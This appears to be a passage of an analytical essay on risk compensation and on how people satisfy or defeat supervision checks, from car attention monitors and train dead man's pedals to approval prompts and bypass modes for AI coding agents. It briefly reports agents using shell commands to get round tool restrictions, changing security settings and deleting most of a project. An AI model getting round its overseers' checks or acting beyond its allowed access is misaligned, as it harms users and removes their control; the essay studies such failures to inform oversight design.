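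Most of these studies, however, compared people who wear helmets by choice with people who don't, and cautious people are more likely to wear one. Only three measured the same cyclists without a helmet and then with one. Those three are better evidence than the other 20, and none of them supported risk compensation.

Even so, whether one of these studies supports risk compensation depends on how the term is defined. Phillips and colleagues found that cyclists who were used to helmets rode more slowly without one, while other cyclists' speed did not change. Esmaeilikia and colleagues do not count this as support because they define risk compensation as taking more risk after putting a helmet on. That definition seems too strict, since someone who slows down when they lose protection is making the same trade as Henderson did when his daughter undid her seat belt. But regular wearers may also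 slow down because riding without a helmet feels strange, and the lack of response among the other cyclists counts against a general effect.

Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One found that motorists left less room when overtaking a cyclist who wore a helmet, which is a change in the motorists' behaviour, not the cyclist's. In the other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, including a task of inflating a balloon on a computer screen. A helmet offers no protection in that task, so they had no added safety to offset. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety and made them bolder in general. If so, the offset model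 does not describe what happened.

The evidence on face masks is more recent and more divided. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask. In 5 of 6 field experiments, masks made no difference to distance or increased it. Seres, Balleyer and colleagues (2021), in *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also report that masks increased distance in a field experiment.

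One of the laboratory experiments also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not involved. Participants stood about that far from a masked person and further from an unmasked one. They were responding to perceived danger, but the mask did not lead them to take more risk than usual by standing closer.

People who wear masks can change more than their distance from others. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data to compare behaviour before and after American states and counties ordered people to wear masks. Under these orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. They may still have been as careful around others as before. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the extra time away from home increased transmission overall. Similarly,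 a study that measured only how carefully users review an AI agent's actions would miss an increase in how much they delegate.

### Hedlund's four conditions

Evidence of compensation is stronger for brakes than for belts. In a study of taxis travelling between Oslo and its airport, which Vrolix also describes, drivers with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for drivers without them. This may be because drivers can feel better brakes working whenever they use them, but learn nothing about an airbag until they crash. However, some insurance data show more injury claims after carmakers made airbags standard. In one analysis, claims rose in two of the four periods and did not change in the others.

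Vrolix sets out four conditions that make risk compensation more likely, which James Hedlund proposed in a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000:

- **Visibility:** the person notices the measure.
- **Effect:** the measure changes how the task feels, the person's attitude or their sense of danger.
- **Motivation:** the person has something to gain from behaving differently.
- **Control:** the person is free to behave differently.

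Hedlund's rule of thumb is that people are unlikely to compensate if any of the four conditions is missing. The conditions don't predict how much people will compensate when all four are present, but they help in comparing measures that nobody has tested side by side.

| Measure | Visible? | Affects the person? | Motive to change? | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | Yes, though regular wearers may stop noticing it | Slightly; driving feels much the same | Yes: a faster journey | Yes: speed and following distance |
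| Hands-on-wheel reminder | Yes | Yes: it interrupts, and may reassure | Yes: rest, or time on a phone | Yes: where to look and what to think about |
| Approval prompt | Yes | Yes: it interrupts, and may reassure | Yes: more work done with less effort | Yes: which tasks and accounts to hand over, and whether to read |
| Unseen automated reviewer | No, unless the user hears about it or it blocks something | Only indirectly, if the agent seems more reliable | Yes: more work done | Yes: which tasks and accounts to hand over |

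The automated reviewer fails the first condition most clearly. In Trębacz and colleagues' Codex snapshot, the model that replaced the human approver refused only 7 of 10,000 actions, so a user could work for a long time without seeing it do anything. But if the reviewer stops the agent's worst mistakes without the user noticing, the user sees an agent that rarely makes serious mistakes and may trust it with more. A driver can likewise learn that a car stops quickly without knowing what kind of brakes it has. Advertising the reviewer would also make it visible.

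Vrolix also lists a factor that Elvik adapted from earlier work, which is that people are more likely to relax if they were already being careful about the danger. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when engineers widen it. Similarly, an approval prompt should have the most influence on users who had kept an agent out of their email because they feared what it might do, since users who never worried about this have no caution to give up.

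### Protection and effort

The approval prompt meets all four conditions in the table, and seems to meet the second more fully than a seat belt does. But Hedlund counts two different things as an effect. Better brakes affect drivers by making the car easier to stop, while an uncomfortable helmet affects a motorcyclist by being a nuisance. Only the first kind of effect gives the person extra safety to trade for something else. An approval prompt is a nuisance, but that doesn't show whether it also makes the user feel safer.

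An attention check works only if the person actually pays attention, whereas a seat belt, once fastened, protects its wearer whether or not they think about it. An approval prompt protects nobody if the user doesn't read it, and a hands-on-wheel reminder does little for a driver who touches the wheel while thinking about something else.

Risk compensation occurs only if users believe that the check protects them. Someone who thinks an AI company added prompts to satisfy its lawyers feels no safer, and so has no reason to give the agent more access. That person still has a reason to click through the prompts without reading them, because reading takes time and seems pointless. Risk compensation does not explain this behavior, since people can avoid effort whether or not they feel protected.

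A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, which the user values at 10 cents, and catches 90% of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and would cost the user $200, reading saves 18 cents on average, so it is worthwhile. If the agent improves until only one action in 10,000 is harmful, reading saves less than 2 cents, and a user who then stops reading may be showing justified trust. If the error rate instead stays at one in 1,000 but a client bears the $200 loss, reading is still worthwhile overall, but a selfish user gains nothing from it and will skip it. In both cases the user delegates exactly as much as before, and the decision to stop reading does not depend on believing that the prompt makes the agent safer.

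Some driving experiments fit either explanation. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and carmakers designed it mainly for comfort. In another study that Vrolix reviews, Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers on a test track to press the brake when the brake lights of the car in front came on. With adaptive cruise control on, they did so within a safe time about a third less often. Their reactions alone cannot show whether they felt protected by the system or welcomed the chance to pay less attention.

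Removing a check would help show whether users had been compensating for it or only avoiding effort. Users who had been compensating would probably take back some of the agent's access, while those avoiding effort would probably delegate as much as before. The two behaviors also call for different remedies. Shorter and clearer prompts make it easier to pay attention, which should reduce avoidance, but they could encourage compensation if they make the agent seem safer than it is.

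The same user can give the agent more access and also approve its prompts without reading them. Such a user may trust the check without trusting their own vigilance, because they assume that the agent will ask before doing anything dangerous and take a lack of prompts as a sign that all is well. This combination of more access and unread approvals raised expected harm in the earlier numerical example.

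## The view that people learn to satisfy the check

On this view, supervisors who want to save effort learn from repeated reminders, by trial and error, what a check measures, when it comes and what clears it. They then do just enough to pass. This learned minimal compliance is a mild form of gaming. It requires no plan to cheat and no equipment, although some drivers go further and hang a weight on the steering wheel. It differs from habituation in that people who have learned to do the minimum still notice the signal and respond to it promptly.

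The main evidence comes from *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), which followed 14 drivers who each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used a partial automation system like Tesla's Autopilot before. Cameras in the car recorded the driver's face and hands, the central display and the road ahead.

### How Autopilot checked for attention

At the time, Autopilot relied on a torque sensor, which registers turning force on the steering wheel. A hand resting still on the wheel may apply too little force to register, while a nudge from a knee counts. The car also had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention.

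If the sensor registered nothing for long enough, the display showed a small grey icon of two hands on a wheel, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. This first stage was silent and could last about 15 seconds. Then the icon turned red, the light flashed faster and the car beeped once, and later twice. At the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver lost the use of automated steering for the rest of the trip, which Mueller and colleagues call a lockout. The sequence sometimes skipped stages, and in three cases it went straight from the silent icon to the lockout.

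Until then, a driver could clear the alert without looking at the road, by nudging the wheel, turning a scroll dial on it or pressing a stalk. Drivers nudged the wheel in 66% of alerts, including 126 times with a knee or another part of the body, and used the dial in 14%.

### What changed over the month

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. They cleared 98% of them at the silent first stage, after three seconds on average.

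| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

First-stage alerts per mile rose by 26% and escalated alerts fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues had suggested this might happen. Regular users of such systems tend to find the early reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much worse, so a driver who has learned the timing can let first-stage alerts come more often, as long as the later ones do not.

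The researchers also examined what drivers did from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. In first-stage episodes, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Glances away from the road, other than at the display, rose by 9 points, as did time spent on unrelated activities such as using a phone or eating. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just under three seconds to put one back in both the first week and the last. But drivers who let go again after an alert did so about a second sooner in the last week than in the first.

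About half of the first-stage alerts came while the driver already had a hand on the wheel, as did four in five alerts of any kind in the first week. These drivers were following Tesla's rule to keep their hands on the wheel, but they were alerted anyway because they were not moving the wheel. They could learn from this that they had to nudge the wheel, not just hold it, to satisfy the check.

The 26% rise understates the change, because the share of alerts that began with both hands off the wheel also grew. The table's percentages and the first-stage rates imply roughly 50 of these alerts per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 190 in week 4. Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140. These are rough estimates, since the researchers could not see the driver's hands in almost a fifth of the episodes. They suggest that drivers got better at satisfying the sensor while they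 held the wheel, but also let go much more often for long enough to set off a reminder.

Although drivers let go of the wheel in these episodes, the time they spent watching the road can hardly have changed, because the 9-point rise in glances elsewhere came with an 8-point fall in glances at the display. The reminder itself had a larger effect on where they looked. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77% before a first-stage alert to 56% during it, mostly because they turned to the display, where the reminder was.

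### Windows for distraction, or a working deterrent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, carried out the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published both readings of it. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey says that drivers who learn to equate paying attention with nudging the wheel will nudge the wheel. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, says that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards must ensure the change makes them more attentive.

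Harkey's interpretation fits the hands-off figures. The drivers had found periods when they could do something else, and they ended each one with a quick movement. Between the first week and the last, roughly 25 more first-stage alerts appeared for every escalated alert that disappeared. That could still be an improvement, because a crash becomes more likely the longer a driver looks away. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the supposed engagement between them does little good.

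The case for deterrence rests on the later stages. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one. But only four of the 14 drivers had any, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mainly reflects that driver's learning. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes of a lockout, two of them after two seconds. Slowing the car would probably not have been enough to deter these drivers if they could have resumed at once, unless they had not understood the message on the display.

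Neither reading is very certain, because the data come from only 14 people, 12 of them men, using one system. The number of alerts also varied so much between drivers that a few of them produced a large part of the data. All of the drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot, and a month may be too short to show how they would behave once they were used to both.

Nobody in the study drove without reminders, so it can't show that reminders caused the distraction. This is its most important gap. Drivers may get bored or grow comfortable with automation whatever the car does to keep them alert. If a group without reminders had become distracted faster, the reminders would have been doing some good even as drivers learned to satisfy them with a nudge. The study also can't show that lockouts caused the fall in escalated alerts, since nobody drove without the threat of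 one. Testing drivers without reminders or lockouts would be hard to justify on public roads.

Risk compensation might also have contributed, if drivers felt safer looking at a phone because they expected the car to alert them to look back at the road.

### Distraction in Volvo's Pilot Assist

A companion study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), compared the same people with and without partial automation. The researchers lent Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, which required hands on the wheel and, like Autopilot, used torque sensors to check. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version.

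The researchers measured how often drivers did something that took both their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's screen, eating or grooming. The table gives the share of motorway driving time spent on these activities in the first and second halves of the month.

| Group | Driving unassisted | Using Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
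| B (10 drivers) | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. They seem to have become less cautious as they came to trust the system. But the figures for the second half of the month are based on an hour of assisted driving in group A and little more than half an hour in group B, and the increase in group A was not statistically significant.

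Group C provides much more data. From the start, its drivers were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when they drove unassisted, although the difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks. They also had the strongest reminders of the three groups, because the second update had added colour changes and repeating tones. These results do not show that stronger reminders increased distraction, because the groups also differed in other ways. Reagan and colleagues recruited group C under a different mileage rule, and its training emphasised the benefits of the automation. Its drivers also spent far more time on motorways, where the system works best.

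Group B provides the most telling evidence on minimal compliance. In the second half of the month, its drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time they used Pilot Assist, but spent almost a quarter of that time on other activities, nearly all of them tasks such as eating and grooming. They fully met the hands-on requirement without giving the road their full attention. The data cover very little driving, but they illustrate how little a hand on the wheel reveals about what the driver is doing.

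Pilot Assist came with reminders throughout, so this study can't separate their effect from that of the automation either. Drivers also chose when to switch it on. If they preferred to use it on quiet stretches, where they might have done other things, such as eating, even without it, the road would explain some of the difference from unassisted driving.

### Whether cameras do better

A camera that follows the driver's eyes measures something much closer to attention than a torque sensor does. *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), a fact sheet from the American motoring association AAA, describes a road test in which cars that monitored the steering wheel let drivers stay disengaged for about six miles at 65 miles an hour. Cars with cameras allowed about two miles, which still takes nearly two minutes at that speed.

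Two fatal crashes in 2024 showed some of what a camera can miss. Both involved Ford's BlueCruise in hands-free mode, which uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the drivers were doing.

In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a stationary car and killed its driver. In the five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for between 1 and 1.6 seconds each, and at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system monitoring his attention classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It was designed to alert the driver after he had looked away for five seconds without a break, and each glance at the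 road, however short, restarted the count.

A driver who fully exploited that rule could repeatedly look away for almost five seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds. They would be looking away about 96% of the time and would never receive an alert. The San Antonio driver was not doing this, since he received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Both times he looked back at the road in time to prevent the next stage, but he still did not see the car in front of him. According to the NTSB, he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash looking elsewhere.

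Nothing suggests that he knew how the count worked. He told police he had been following directions to a charging station, and someone reading a map on a screen will glance up and down in much the same way. So a driver can satisfy a badly chosen measure without having learned to, though learning would probably make the pattern more common. Pnina Gershon, an MIT researcher who worked on both the Tesla and the Volvo studies, uses the term "check behaviors" for glances just long enough to avoid an alert and brief touches of the wheel for the same purpose. In the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), she says drivers sometimes develop them as they adapt to being monitored.

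The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The Ford's driver was impaired, travelling at about 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone, and probably using a phone. An image from two seconds before the impact shows her facing forward and holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same kind of car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen, because the phone was in the same direction as the road and the camera could not see the phone.

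Two crashes can't show how often cameras fail, and they leave out every occasion when an alert made a driver look up in time. The NTSB itself considers Ford's combination of gaze and steering-wheel monitoring an improvement on the steering wheel alone. It also notes that better rules exist, such as that of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. Euro NCAP expects a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the clock. Drivers could learn that rule too, but they would have to watch the road for ten times as long as the shortest glance that restarted Ford's count.

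The most favourable results come from a much longer trial, reported in *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues, 2025). Over 14 months, 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles with a partial automation system not yet on sale. Each driver averaged about 13,000 miles, more than all the drivers in the Autopilot study combined. Drivers responded quickly and reliably to the monitoring system's escalating alerts and showed no sign of habituation.

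This is good evidence that people don't necessarily start ignoring alerts, even after a year. It is less informative about minimal compliance, because drivers who do the minimum also respond quickly and reliably. Drivers in the Autopilot study responded this way, as did the San Antonio driver eight seconds before he crashed. To tell whether the alerts kept people attentive, researchers would need to know how often drivers triggered them and what drivers did between alerts.

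Cameras also can't help if drivers turn them off. Subaru's DriverFocus watches drivers whether or not they are using automation, and in IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, Harkey calls owners' high acceptance of it surprising and very encouraging. The survey behind his comment, *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, asked owners how they used the system and what they thought of it, but did not measure how they drove. According to the survey paper, the drivers who receive the most alerts are likely to be the ones who would benefit most. Those drivers may also have the strongest reason to find a way around the alerts.

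### What users of AI agents could learn

How far this carries over to AI agents depends on what a check measures and what happens when someone fails it. Suppose watch mode treats mouse movement as the sign of an active user. Someone who sits still while reading a long email would trigger a pause, just as drivers with a motionless hand on the wheel triggered reminders. The user would learn that moving the mouse keeps the agent running and that reading does not. They could then turn to something else and move the mouse now and then.

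The records might look different from Tesla's, though. Autopilot's first stage barely inconvenienced drivers, so they let it happen more often. A pause in watch mode stops the work immediately, which gives users a reason to avoid even the first one. Pauses would then become rarer as users learned to satisfy the check, and a company that counted them might conclude that its users were supervising better.

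Users have no timing to learn with an approval prompt, because they know from the beginning that a click clears it at once. But they can learn that approving lets the work continue, while refusing stops it and may mean having to explain what they want instead. Drivers who ignored Autopilot's attention checks for too long lost the system for the rest of the trip, whereas a user who approves everything faces no penalty until a harmful action gets through.

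## Devices and settings that defeat the check

A driver who nudges the steering wheel on time must at least notice the reminder, but a supervisor with a defeat device doesn't have to. Drivers and office workers have had to buy or improvise such devices, often in secret, whereas companies that make AI agents offer settings that have the same effect.

### The Autopilot Buddy

In 2018, Tesla owners could buy the Autopilot Buddy, a $199 accessory that clamped magnetically to the steering wheel. Its maker marketed it as a "nag reduction device", while Electrek described it as simply a weight made to fit the wheel. Autopilot's sensor registers turning force regardless of the source, so the weight could substitute for a driver's hand. It may even have satisfied the check more reliably than a real hand, since drivers in the Autopilot reminder study often got alerts while resting a hand on the wheel.

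In *Device That Fools Tesla's Autopilot Is in Government's Crosshairs*, Fleishman (2018) describes a device that disabled many of the car's warnings. The seller's website carried numerous disclaimers, including one that the product was for track use only. Racetracks rarely have lanes for Autopilot to follow, so it is unlikely that many buyers took this restriction seriously.

In June 2018, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, sent the seller a cease-and-desist letter. Its *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) called the device unacceptable because it disabled an important safeguard and could endanger customers and other road users. The seller had ten days to certify that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution in the United States. Tesla supported the move, according to Green's *Correction* (2018). The seller's website stopped taking American orders on the day of the announcement but still accepted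 orders from abroad.

The order covered only one product and did not reduce demand for it. Teslarati's *Third-party Tesla accessory store begins sale of Autopilot steering wheel cheat device* reports that an accessory shop called TapTes later offered its own detachable weight, taking advantage of publicity from a Consumer Reports test that had tricked Autopilot. TapTes then withdrew the weight and said it would destroy all its units. Regulators can stop shops from selling such devices but can do little about drivers who improvise their own.

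Demand for the Buddy seems to have arisen after Tesla made the check stricter. Electrek explains that the device's sellers were referring to an earlier version of Autopilot with less aggressive alerts. Since an update in September 2016, Autopilot had also switched itself off when a driver ignored repeated warnings. Stricter reminders make inattention more troublesome, so drivers have more reason to want a way around them.

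### The 2023 recall and the cabin camera

By 2021, NHTSA was investigating Autopilot itself. Some drivers had found the hands-on-wheel check easy to fool (AgriNews, 2023), and Teslas kept crashing into emergency vehicles parked on highways. The agency later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads. Tesla still disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

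The remedy was a software update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), it included larger alerts, closer monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers whose inattention had repeatedly forced it to disengage. Another part was meant to stop drivers from thinking Autopilot was still steering when it wasn't, but it was optional, and drivers could turn it off again even while driving. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars now have the update.

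It is less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened a review in April 2024, and its *ODI Resume* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. That count is weak evidence because it doesn't include how many miles those cars had driven. Also, in 11 of the 20 crashes, the car had lost its grip on a slippery road or the driver had accidentally cancelled the automated steering.

In a test with the cabin camera obscured, engineers at NHTSA's research centre found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. The result was preliminary, but it suggests that a driver could undo part of the remedy by covering the camera. NHTSA appears not to have closed the review.

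A newer device puts a false face in front of the camera. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving*, drawing on Wired's reporting, describes ping-pong-ball-sized doll heads, some resembling celebrities, that Chinese shopping sites sell to Tesla owners as "travel companions". Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla* (2026) gives a price of about a twentieth of what the Autopilot Buddy cost. A better measure of attention is evidently not always more expensive to fake, though the price doesn't show how reliably the heads work.

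In the United States, complaints about such evasion now focus on Tesla and its regulator more than on sellers. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports a letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi to the transportation secretary. The letter cites 43 videos found by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards perform when something blocks the camera or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat. Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, also requires an attentive driver, but the agency's two recent investigations into it mainly concern the software's driving in poor visibility and its traffic violations.

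Some owners no longer hide what they are doing. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, describes one who filmed himself playing a video game all the way to his destination and boasted that he had beaten the eye-tracking camera. Such videos suggest that these drivers don't expect to be punished. They can't show how common the behaviour is, because people post them to attract attention, and a sleeping driver may have got past the camera without a device.

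### The dead man's pedal at Waterfall

Railways had the same problem earlier with the dead man's pedal, which applies a train's brakes unless the driver keeps a foot on it, so that the train stops if the driver collapses. On Sydney's Tangara trains, drivers had to hold the pedal in a middle position, and too much or too little pressure triggered the emergency brakes. They could instead twist a handle and hold it there.

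On 31 January 2003, a Tangara train carrying 47 passengers left Waterfall station and accelerated until it overturned on a curve at about 117 kilometres an hour. The driver and six passengers died. According to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*, the inquiry found that the driver had a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs kept the pedal in position. It ruled out deliberate conduct by the driver. The equipment passed its functional tests after the accident, so it had not broken down.

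The NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, *Waterfall*, explains how this could happen. On the trains that investigators measured, a driver needed 84 to 96 newtons of force to press the pedal into position, but it then stayed there until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, so a limp leg might be enough to hold it. The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. Investigators had volunteers of the same height and weight feign unconsciousness in a simulator, and found that a driver over 110 kilograms could hold the pedal involuntarily by resting both feet well forward on it.

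The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had been warned 14 years earlier, in November 1988, when one of its instructors reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer at first could not reproduce this, then accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver over 115 kilograms. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had improved the system's safety after that. Routine inspections could not have exposed the fault, because an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on, which tested only whether an alert driver could satisfy the check.

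Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose, by wedging a flag from the cab against it. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled at random. In eight, someone had applied a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the flagstick from slipping. Unofficial maintenance practices may have caused some of the marks, so the marks don't show how many drivers did this. The motive is also uncertain, but drivers had complained that the system was difficult to use and linked it to something like repetitive strain injury. Holding a pedal or handle in place for a whole shift is tiring even for an attentive driver.

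Other trains in the state had a vigilance control, which brakes the train if the driver goes a set time without carrying out certain tasks or acknowledging a signal. A report for the inquiry concluded that a vigilance control already in use on another fleet would have prevented the accident. The driver probably did nothing in the last 68 seconds or so before the derailment, and an unconscious person cannot acknowledge a signal. The investigators still warned against relying on vigilance controls alone, because a train could reach a dangerous speed before the control had completed its cycle.

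Checks on AI agents differ in whether they require repeated action. A page left open on a screen stays open after the supervisor leaves. An approval prompt requires a new action each time, so the agent waits if the user has fainted or left. The prompt loses this advantage once something else supplies the approval.

### Simulated activity at work

Employers who monitor computer activity use a check much like the inactivity timer in watch mode, and employees have learned to defeat it. In May 2024, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth- and investment-management unit. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024) quotes disclosures to the financial industry's regulator that mention simulated keyboard activity "creating impression of active work". Devices and programs that simulate activity, often called mouse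 movers or mouse jigglers, became popular when people began working from home during the pandemic, and some cost less than $20.

Pringle (2024), in *Wells Fargo has fired a bunch of employees*, describes the dismissed staff as pretending to work. That may be true of all of them, but keyboard activity is a poor measure of work. An adviser on the phone with a client may type nothing for an hour, so counting keystrokes gives even conscientious staff a reason to simulate them. The disclosures don't make clear whether any of the dismissed employees had that excuse, or whether they were working from home.

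A mouse mover would probably satisfy any watch mode that relied on mouse or keyboard activity, and its owner would not need to know anything about AI agents. Wells Fargo could dismiss employees for deceiving it, but a company that offers a consumer agent has no comparable sanction, except perhaps suspending the account, and may be unable to detect the deception.

### Allow rules and bypass mode in Claude Code

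Users of coding agents rarely need to deceive anyone, because they can switch the prompts off. The best figures on how many do so come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, does much of its work through shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user could do on the same computer.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers effectively equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

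Anthropic does not say whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, which seems the more natural reading, they add up to 48 of the 49.5 percentage points, so nearly everyone who wrote a rule would have written one with hardly any limits. Even on the other reading, about 24% of users had such a rule.

Many of them may not have meant to allow so much. The near-equivalent rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Such a program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs, so a rule that seems to permit one tool covers practically everything. These users may believe that prompts still protect them, although the agent can do serious damage without triggering one. The rule defeats the check without the user intending it, as the driver's legs did at Waterfall.

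The bypass figure counts sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines that held nothing valuable, where a prompt would protect very little. Anthropic published the numbers to support its decision to make automated review the default, which gives it a reason to emphasise how often people avoid prompts. But the company can count the allow rules in settings files, so they are better evidence than users' own accounts of how careful they are.

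Automated review became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, so fewer sessions may now start in bypass mode. While automated review is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

The closest equivalent of the Autopilot Buddy would be a program that clicks "approve" on its user's behalf. There seem to be no published figures on how many people use one. Someone who can turn on bypass mode has little reason to use such a program, since the result is the same. Employees would have more reason if their employer required the prompts and prevented them from changing the setting.

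### Automatic approval in reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents misusing their access to files. "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once", is a common nickname for a setting that approves everything. Most of the reports came from the code-hosting site GitHub. In all, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

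Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt had too little information for the user to make an informed decision. A few reports involved both. In one case, a user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues knew whether recovery was possible, 40% involved files or secrets that nobody could fully recover.

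The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that automatic approval adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, while Anthropic's figure describes one product in one month. People also tend to report disasters, and a user who refuses a harmful command has none to report. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many actions ran with and without prompts, and how much harm followed in each group.

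Zhong and colleagues say that users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. This is plausible, but their evidence is a collection of accident reports, not a survey of users' motives. They also describe a more specific cause. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, which can block legitimate work such as running tests. When a command fails there, the agent asks to run it again outside the sandbox. After enough of these requests, some users turn off the sandbox, which protects them even when they aren't paying attention.

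Agents can get around restrictions too, whereas a car does not tamper with its own steering-wheel check. In 77 reports, limits on an agent's built-in tools did not extend to shell commands, so an agent that could not read or delete a file with those tools could do so through the shell. In a few other reports, agents could change the editor's security settings.

### What each kind of defeat reveals about cost

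People who paid $199 for the Autopilot Buddy must have found the check burdensome. Drivers in the Autopilot reminder study received an alert about once every three miles, or more than 3,000 in 10,000 miles. At that rate, the device would have cost about six cents for each alert it prevented over that distance. The study used later software than the Buddy's first buyers had, so their alert rate may have differed.

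Buyers may have had different reasons for wanting the device, and we can't infer them from the price alone. Some may have been watching the road with a hand on the wheel and wanted to stop false alarms, while others may have wanted to use a phone. More accurate monitoring would remove the first group's reason to buy the device but give the second group a stronger one.

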